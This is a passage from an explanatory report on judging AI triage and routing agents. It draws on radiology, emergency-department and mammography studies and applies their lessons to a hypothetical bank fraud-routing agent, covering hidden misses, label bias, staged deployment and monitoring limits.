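| Order of arrival | 80 min | 890 min | 80 min |
| AI ranking | 36 min | 1,178 min | 114 min |
| AI ranking, fewer misses | 37 min | 1,293 min | 102 min |
| AI ranking with a maximum wait | 39 min | 979 min | 114 min |

The average for collapsed lungs more than halved, but the patients whom the AI missed didn't share in that. If they waited as long as patients with normal X-rays, about 114 minutes, the patients it caught waited about 18, and the average of 36 describes neither group. (This is a rough calculation, because the AI may have moved some missed patients up for another finding.)

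Lowering the miss rate from 18% to 5% didn't shorten the longest wait, because the remaining misses still went to the end of the list. A rule that moved any X-ray to the front after a maximum wait did shorten it, and added only three minutes to the average wait. The longest wait reflects a single patient out of tens of thousands, so the wait that 95% or 99% of urgent cases stay under would be a steadier measure.

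Studies in real hospitals mostly leave out the patients whom the AI misses. The neuroimaging review found two studies that used AI to reorder scans before a radiologist read them. In one, the median time to a report fell from 512 to 19 minutes for non-urgent examinations that the AI flagged as abnormal. Neither study examined the harm from delaying the scans that the AI didn't flag.

*Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) examines a device that looks for blood clots in the lungs at a US hospital. For patients with a clot, the average time to a first report fell from 69 to 47 minutes during working hours. On nights and weekends, it fell by only 3 minutes, which could be chance. These averages include both patients whose clots the device caught and patients whose clots it missed. At its published sensitivity of 90.6%, the device would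 have missed about 100 of the 1,060 patients with clots.

The same data are somewhat reassuring. During working hours, the slowest reports didn't get slower: the time within which 97.5% of clot patients had their reports fell from 425 to 199 minutes, though other changes at the hospital may have contributed. The queueing formula also predicts little harm, because the device examined only one type of scan and fewer than one in a hundred scans in the radiologists' queue could have moved to the front.

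Fewer false alarms can also hurt patients whose condition no device is designed to detect. In the simulation by Mastrianni and colleagues, patients with subarachnoid bleeds went from losing time to gaining it, on average, when the device for subdural bleeds raised enough false alarms to move some of them forward by accident. An update that removed those false alarms would look like a pure improvement in a test of that device, but it would make these patients wait longer.

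To reveal such delays, the bank should record the time from arrival to first opening for every confirmed fraud, and report it separately for frauds the agent marked urgent and those it didn't. It should also set a maximum wait for the low-priority stream. Both steps take little effort, but the maximum wait helps only if the clerk who opens the message reads it properly.

### When the agent learns from its own labels

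If the bank corrects only the four records that drew complaints, the other 16 missed frauds stay in its database as ordinary messages. A new version of the agent trained on this database will learn to treat such messages as safe. The bank may not notice, because it will probably test the new version on the same records. A version that catches ten of the 16 will appear to have raised ten more false alarms, so the bank may reject it.

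The bank could leave out every message that nobody investigated, but that creates a different problem, which Schubert and colleagues describe for electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors order further tests for some patients with normal ECGs because of worrying symptoms or blood results, and those patients often turn out to be ill. If a model learns only from tested patients and sees only their ECGs, it can therefore learn to treat a normal ECG as a sign of disease.

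Researchers trained three models on patients whom doctors had sent for a catheter examination of the heart's arteries. The models predicted which of these patients would get a stent or bypass with an AUC of 0.74 to 0.77. Among patients whom doctors hadn't tested, the same models predicted major cardiac events within 30 days with an AUC of 0.38 to 0.48, which is worse than guessing.

Using a different outcome for the untested patients could explain part of that drop. But models trained on kinds of heart attack visible on an ECG still reached 0.68 to 0.71, while one trained on unstable angina, which often isn't visible, fell to 0.31. This supports the paper's explanation that the models had learned a pattern created by the doctors' choice of whom to test.

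The same could happen at the bank if investigators look into calm, routine-sounding messages only when a clerk has spotted something suspicious in the account. Many of the calm messages they investigate will be fraud, and a model given only the text may learn to rank calm messages above desperate ones. It would do well on investigated messages and badly on the rest.

The bank should therefore store three labels instead of two: "fraud", "checked and not fraud", and "unknown". It should also record each audited message's chance of being picked, so that it can weight those messages correctly in training and testing. When a complaint arrives months later, someone should correct the original label. Since a 5% audit finds only about one missed fraud per 10,000 messages, the bank should keep the first audited frauds out of the training data and use them to test each new version.

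## Judge the agent in live use

An agent that does well on stored messages can still fail in live use, because the mix of cases changes and staff behave differently once the agent is there. An organization can limit the damage by giving the agent authority in stages.

| Stage | Who decides the route | What it can show | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Staff, who never see the agent's route | Errors on current cases, technical faults | How staff and customers react |
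| Advice | Staff, who see the agent's route | Whether staff do better with the agent | How the agent would do alone |
| Limited authority | The agent, for some cases or decisions | Real delays and misses within those limits | What would happen outside them |
| Full delegation | The agent, for every case | Effects on the whole service | Most misses, unless someone audits |

### Silent running

In silent running, the agent routes live cases but nobody acts on its decisions, so its errors do no harm. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent run of Google's program for reading mammograms (X-rays that screen for breast cancer) at 12 London sites in 2023. The researchers had used older data to set the program's threshold. On 115,973 earlier mammograms, from 2015 and 2016, the program would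 have recalled 6.5% of women for more tests, while the first human reader recalled 5.5%.

At the two screening services that run those sites, the program would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women. The first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the researchers changed the threshold, and the program's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Without the silent run, hundreds of women might have come back for needless tests. But the 9,266 cases included only 73 cancers found at screening, too few to show how many more cancers the program would miss at the new threshold. (Google made the program, and many of the researchers work there.)

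Silent running is also the bank's best chance to find frauds the agent would miss. Staff still sort every message, so some of the frauds the agent would have sent to the low-priority stream reach an investigator anyway. Once the agent takes over, the bank will no longer see those frauds. The bank should audit a random sample during this stage too, because staff and agent will miss some of the same frauds. The audit also shows how many frauds the staff miss on their own, and the agent has to miss fewer than that.

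A large comparison with nurses at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York comes close to silent running. Nover, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, had 574 triage nurses record whether they expected each patient to be admitted, over 46,912 visits. They then compared the nurses' answers with those of a model trained on more than a million earlier visits. (The nurses' counts below are calculated from their published error rates.)

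| | Admissions missed | Wrongly predicted admissions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | about 3,210 | about 5,400 | 81.6% |
| Model, threshold 10% | 516 | 16,026 | 64.7% |
| Model, threshold 30% | 2,668 | 4,195 | 85.4% |
| Model, threshold 50% | 4,986 | 1,230 | 86.7% |

At a threshold of 30%, the model missed fewer admissions than the nurses did and raised fewer false alarms. Its accuracy was highest with the threshold at 50%, but at that threshold it missed more than half of the admissions.

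Mount Sinai's *AI Could Help Emergency Rooms Predict Admissions, Driving More Timely, Effective Care* describes the model as a strong predictor on its own because adding the nurses' predictions didn't improve accuracy. However, the model's inputs already included the nurse's notes and the ESI level the nurse assigned. The researchers also tried only one simple way of combining the nurses' predictions with the model's, and they judged it by accuracy.

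Admission is also a poor measure of urgency, since most level 2 patients in these hospitals' records weren't admitted. The study supports using the model to plan hospital beds, but the model hadn't yet been tested live even for that.

### Advice to nurses

TriageGO, a triage tool for emergency departments, uses a patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint and medical problems to estimate the risk of critical illness, emergency surgery and admission. It then recommends a triage level from 1 to 5, with an explanation, and the nurse decides which level to assign.

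Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of artificial intelligence–based triage decision support on emergency department care*, compared the 180 days before and after its introduction at three emergency departments in one US health system. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, used the same data to estimate what the tool was worth, and repeat the main changes (the first row is what remains after subtracting the others):

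| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| Level 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |
| Median stay | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

Nurses sent many more patients to the fast track for minor cases, which probably helped shorten stays. But the number of patients in the top two levels hardly changed while total visits rose by 9%. That could mean less overtriage or more undertriage, and the economic study can't show which because it doesn't report an undertriage rate.

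A before-and-after comparison also can't fully separate the tool's effect from that of everything else that changed. The 180 days before a launch and the 180 days after it fall in opposite halves of the year. The launches ran from May 2021 to April 2023, while hospitals were recovering from the pandemic. Staggering the launches helps, because a single outside event is unlikely to coincide with all three. After adjusting for other differences, the original team credited the tool with 15.6 of the 19 minutes saved.

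The financial gain is less certain than the time saved. Revenue rose by $15.4 million, mostly because the departments saw 9.6% more patients. Levin and colleagues estimate that $12.6 million of this was extra operating margin if most hospital costs are fixed, but only $0.9 million if each extra visit costs as much as any other. Both estimates assume the tool caused all the extra visits. The study assumes that shorter stays make room for more patients, but a 5% shorter stay would make room for only about 5% more visits, roughly half the increase. The calculation also doesn't include any cost for undertriaged patients.

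Danaher, whose subsidiary Radiometer sells the tool, funded the economic study. Six of its eight authors declare ties to Danaher companies, and two of the six are entitled to royalties. The study's results may still be correct, but before relying on them, a hospital should put its own costs into the published model.

### Why results for advice don't carry over

Suppose the bank's staff see Agent A's advice before they route each message, and 100 frauds turn out like this:

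| | Staff chose urgent | Staff chose not urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent advised urgent | 78 | 2 |
| Agent advised not urgent | 12 | 8 |

Staff caught 90 of the 100 frauds, so the vendor could truthfully report a sensitivity of 90% in live use. The agent alone would have caught only 80, because staff found 12 frauds it missed and wrongly overruled it on 2 it had flagged. The live figure can also understate the agent's sensitivity. If staff had wrongly overruled the agent on 20 frauds instead of 2, they would have caught 72, fewer than the agent alone.

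Even the 80 may not hold once the agent replaces the staff. TriageGO works from vital signs and complaints collected at triage, and the Mount Sinai model uses the urgency level the nurse assigned. An agent that replaced the nurse would need another, perhaps worse, source for those inputs. At the bank, the agent might depend on a clerk's note that the customer sounded coached.

Advice also does harm only when somebody follows it. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* reviews studies in which undertriage ranged from 2% to 17.2%, and none of them reported serious harm caused by the tools. In one, 53% of the patients rated as emergencies had no emergency department visit within the next 48 hours. If patients ignore much of the advice, the absence of reported harm is weak evidence that an agent is safe when its routing decisions take effect automatically.

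During the advice stage, the bank should record the route the agent advises and the route the staff member chooses for every message, and report both error rates. For a random sample of messages, staff should choose a route before they see the agent's advice.

### The Infermedica study

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) compared three groups of 6,000 adults at a hospital in Istanbul over 23 days in 2024. Nurses triaged one group with the Emergency Severity Index, one with the Manchester Triage System, and one with Infermedica, an AI tool that recommends an urgency category. The odds of dying in the emergency department were 61% lower with Infermedica than with Manchester (odds ratio 0.39, 95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.47).

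The groups differed, however. Boğa also classified patients as good, moderate or poor risk from their vital signs, symptoms and preliminary diagnoses, using the same definitions for all three methods. In the Infermedica group, 9.9% of patients were poor risk, compared with 20.0% in the Manchester group. Random assignment would almost never produce such a large gap between groups of 6,000. Either the Manchester patients were sicker on arrival, or the triage method influenced the risk label.

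If all the deaths occurred among poor-risk patients, at the same rate under both methods, this imbalance alone would produce an odds ratio of about 0.5. Boğa adjusted for vital signs and existing illnesses, which should remove some of the difference. But the adjustment also included the triage category, which depends on the method under test. The imbalance doesn't fully explain the difference in deaths, because the ESI group had about as many poor-risk patients as the Infermedica group (10.2%) and still had more deaths.

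Other figures call the data themselves into question:

- A confidence interval as narrow as 0.32 to 0.47 implies roughly 375 deaths in the Manchester group, or 6% of its patients. Yet the study excluded anyone with unstable vital signs or in need of immediate lifesaving treatment.
- Every satisfaction score in the Infermedica group was between 8 and 10, and every score in the Manchester group was between 6 and 8, although 12,800 patients answered the survey.
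- Reviewers checked 300 cases per group for triage errors, but the table of errors gives counts out of 6,000.
- The paper calls the study both randomized and observational, and the ethics approval came seven months after the data collection ended.

Boğa declares no conflicts of interest and warns that the study can't establish cause. Until someone independent has checked the patient records, the 0.39 isn't sound evidence that AI triage saves lives.

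### MASAI and the cancers found between screenings

MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, has the strongest design of any live study here. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or screening with an AI program. The program estimated the risk in each mammogram, and that estimate determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. It had limited authority, since at least one radiologist still read every mammogram.

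To measure misses, the researchers counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. Doctors usually find these cancers in the same way in both groups, whatever the program decided. Some of them weren't visible at the screening, so the count overstates the misses, but it should do so about equally in both groups.

Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts:

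| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. The researchers decided in advance that the AI method would pass if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%. The ratio of the two groups' rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the method passed narrowly. If both groups had had the same number of interval cancers, the confidence interval would have reached about 1.35 and the method would have failed. The difference of 11 interval cancers could easily be chance, so the result doesn't establish the claim in the university's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases".

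The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because it doesn't show how many women benefit from earlier detection. The published figures imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76. But only 11 fewer cancers were found afterwards in the AI group. Two random groups of this size should contain about the same number of cancers, so most of the extra ones found with AI would probably have surfaced in a later screening round or never caused symptoms. Earlier detection may still help many of these women.

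*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that MASAI also ran an interim analysis of its first 80,033 women, which found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. This gave some assurance that detection hadn't fallen sharply, well before anyone could count the interval cancers.

A more cautious way to limit the program's authority is to let it add checks but never remove them. In a British study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, human readers handled every mammogram as usual. If they decided against a recall but the AI tool recommended one, senior readers looked again. A bank could likewise start by letting its agent move messages into the urgent queue but never out of it, as long as the extra messages don't clog that queue.

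### A random trial at the bank

The bank could copy MASAI by randomly assigning customers to the agent or to staff, then counting the missed frauds that come to light within 30 days. It should assign customers rather than individual messages, so that someone who writes three times stays in one group. The two groups also need separate investigators. If they share a queue, the agent's false alarms delay the investigation of frauds that staff found, and the agent looks better than it is.

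Such a trial takes a long time because missed frauds are rare. If the two groups truly have the same miss rate, the bank needs about 470 known misses in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 20% increase. Agent A misses 20 frauds per 10,000 messages, and linked follow-up finds about half of them. With 10,000 messages a week split between the groups, the trial would take almost two years. Ruling out a 50% increase would take about 19 weeks.

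### Agents that act alone

Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026) tested a bolder rule in Spain, under which an AI program would mark low-risk mammograms as normal without a radiologist reading them. They applied this method and standard double reading in parallel to all 31,301 women, so every mammogram was still read, and the study was in effect a silent test of full delegation for low-risk cases.

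In a mammography trial, an AI method cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. Allegretto's news report, *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, gives recall rates of 5.5% with AI and 4.8% without. It says this met the trial's standard for recalls, but the trial's abstract says it didn't. Cancers that both methods missed will emerge only with longer follow-up.

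In Britain, a program called DERM already decides some cases alone. Staff photograph a suspicious patch of skin, and DERM can move patients out of the urgent cancer pathway if it rates the patch harmless. NICE, which advises the National Health Service on treatments and technology, has recommended DERM for three years while the service collects more evidence, according to its *AI skin cancer detection system gets green light for conditional NHS use*. UKAuthority's *AI powered skin cancer detection tool approved for conditional NHS use* reports that hospitals may use DERM with or without a professional reviewing the cases it rates harmless.

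NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* makes an exception for people with black or brown skin, for whom there is less evidence. A professional must review their cases. Hospitals must also monitor DERM's performance regularly. A bank could likewise keep people in charge of second-language messages until it has enough results for those messages.

The evidence on DERM comes largely from its maker, Skin Analytics. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* covers two hospitals. Second readers checked patients whom DERM would have discharged, and a cancer counted as missed if a discharged patient came back with it within six months, so a slow-growing cancer diagnosed in the seventh month would not be counted. Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) note in a commentary that the company changed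 the program partway through the study.

A later poster by McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, reports a negative predictive value of 99.5% for all skin cancers, so about one in 200 of the lesions that DERM cleared was a cancer. Whether that is acceptable depends on what share of all the cancers DERM missed and how soon those patients came back.

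### Why a steady escalation rate doesn't show safety

An escalation rate counts how many cases reach a person, so it can stay flat even when the kinds of cases being escalated change considerably.

In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of the program used in MASAI on the same 117,709 Norwegian mammograms. The old version gave 10.1% of them its highest risk score, and the new one 10.7%. Among 200 interval cancers, which radiologists had missed, the old version gave the top score to 90 and the new one to 89. Only 66 cancers were in both groups, because the new version dropped 24 and added 23 others.

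Suppose the bank's agent escalates 5.5% of messages and catches 80 of the 100 frauds in every 10,000 messages. A new scam then adds 60 frauds per 10,000 messages, all in calm wording that the agent treats as routine. The escalation rate stays at about 5.5%, but sensitivity falls from 80% to 50% (80 of 160). This steady rate should worry the bank, because an agent that recognized the scam would have escalated more messages.

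The escalation rate can also stay steady because managers keep adjusting the cut-off. If they set it so that reviewers always get 550 messages a week, the rate reflects only how many reviewers the bank employs.

### A monitoring plan with limits

The bank should write down its limits before launch, along with what happens when the agent crosses one. Otherwise people will argue about whether a bad month counts while the agent carries on. Suppose the bank receives 10,000 messages a week, has accepted Agent A's error rates, and audits 470 low-priority messages each week. A plan might look like this:

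| What the bank measures | Limit | If the agent crosses it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed frauds in the audit sample | 4 in one week, or 16 in a ten-week period | People route all messages again |
| Missed frauds among second-language customers (200 checks a week) | 8 in a ten-week period | People route that group's messages |
| Escalation rate | Less than half or more than double the rate in silent running | Someone reads 100 recent messages from each stream within a day |
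| Waiting time by stream | 95% of urgent messages opened within 30 minutes, every low-priority message within 4 hours | More staff, or a higher threshold that the ratio's owner approves |
| Repeat of the fixed test at each update | Any loss of sensitivity that chance can't explain | The old version stays in use |

For Agent A, the main audit finds about one missed fraud a week. Four in one week would happen by chance about once a year, so the first limit causes few false alarms. If sensitivity falls to 20%, the limit has a better than even chance of triggering an alarm within a week.

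The ten-week limit is meant to catch slower decline. If sensitivity falls from 80% to 60%, the audit has an 84% chance of finding at least 16 misses in ten weeks, compared with 5% if sensitivity hasn't changed. But by then the agent will have missed about 400 frauds instead of 200. Complaints, linked records and planted cases often give an earlier warning, so a cluster of these warnings should trigger a larger audit at once.

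Second-language customers need a separate sample because the ordinary audit would include only about 50 of their messages a week. If the bank missed frauds among them as rarely as among everyone else, 200 checks a week would find three or four missed frauds in ten weeks. At the higher rate in the earlier calibration example, the checks would find about ten. A limit of eight missed frauds in ten weeks would distinguish the two rates fairly well.

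When the vendor updates the model and the new version passes the fixed test, the bank should run it silently beside the old one for at least two weeks. It should compare the two case by case, as in the repeated-run tests, and restart the ten-week counts from zero. The contract has to let the bank delay an update so that it can do this.

The person who can take cases away from the agent shouldn't also be responsible for the savings it produces. If the agent crosses a limit, it can go back one stage instead of being switched off. It could then advise staff instead of deciding, or have its decisions stand only when it moves a message up.

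All of these limits depend on having people who can take cases back from the agent. If a person needs one minute to route a message, 10,000 messages take 167 hours, or a working week for four or five people. A bank that has dismissed all its routing staff can't enforce the limits. The staff it keeps also need practice, particularly since customers may be angry by the time a person takes over, as in the late handovers at Alibaba. One day each month, the bank could have people route every message while the agent processes the same messages without its decisions being used. This would keep the staff in practice and give the evaluator a new comparison between the agent and people.
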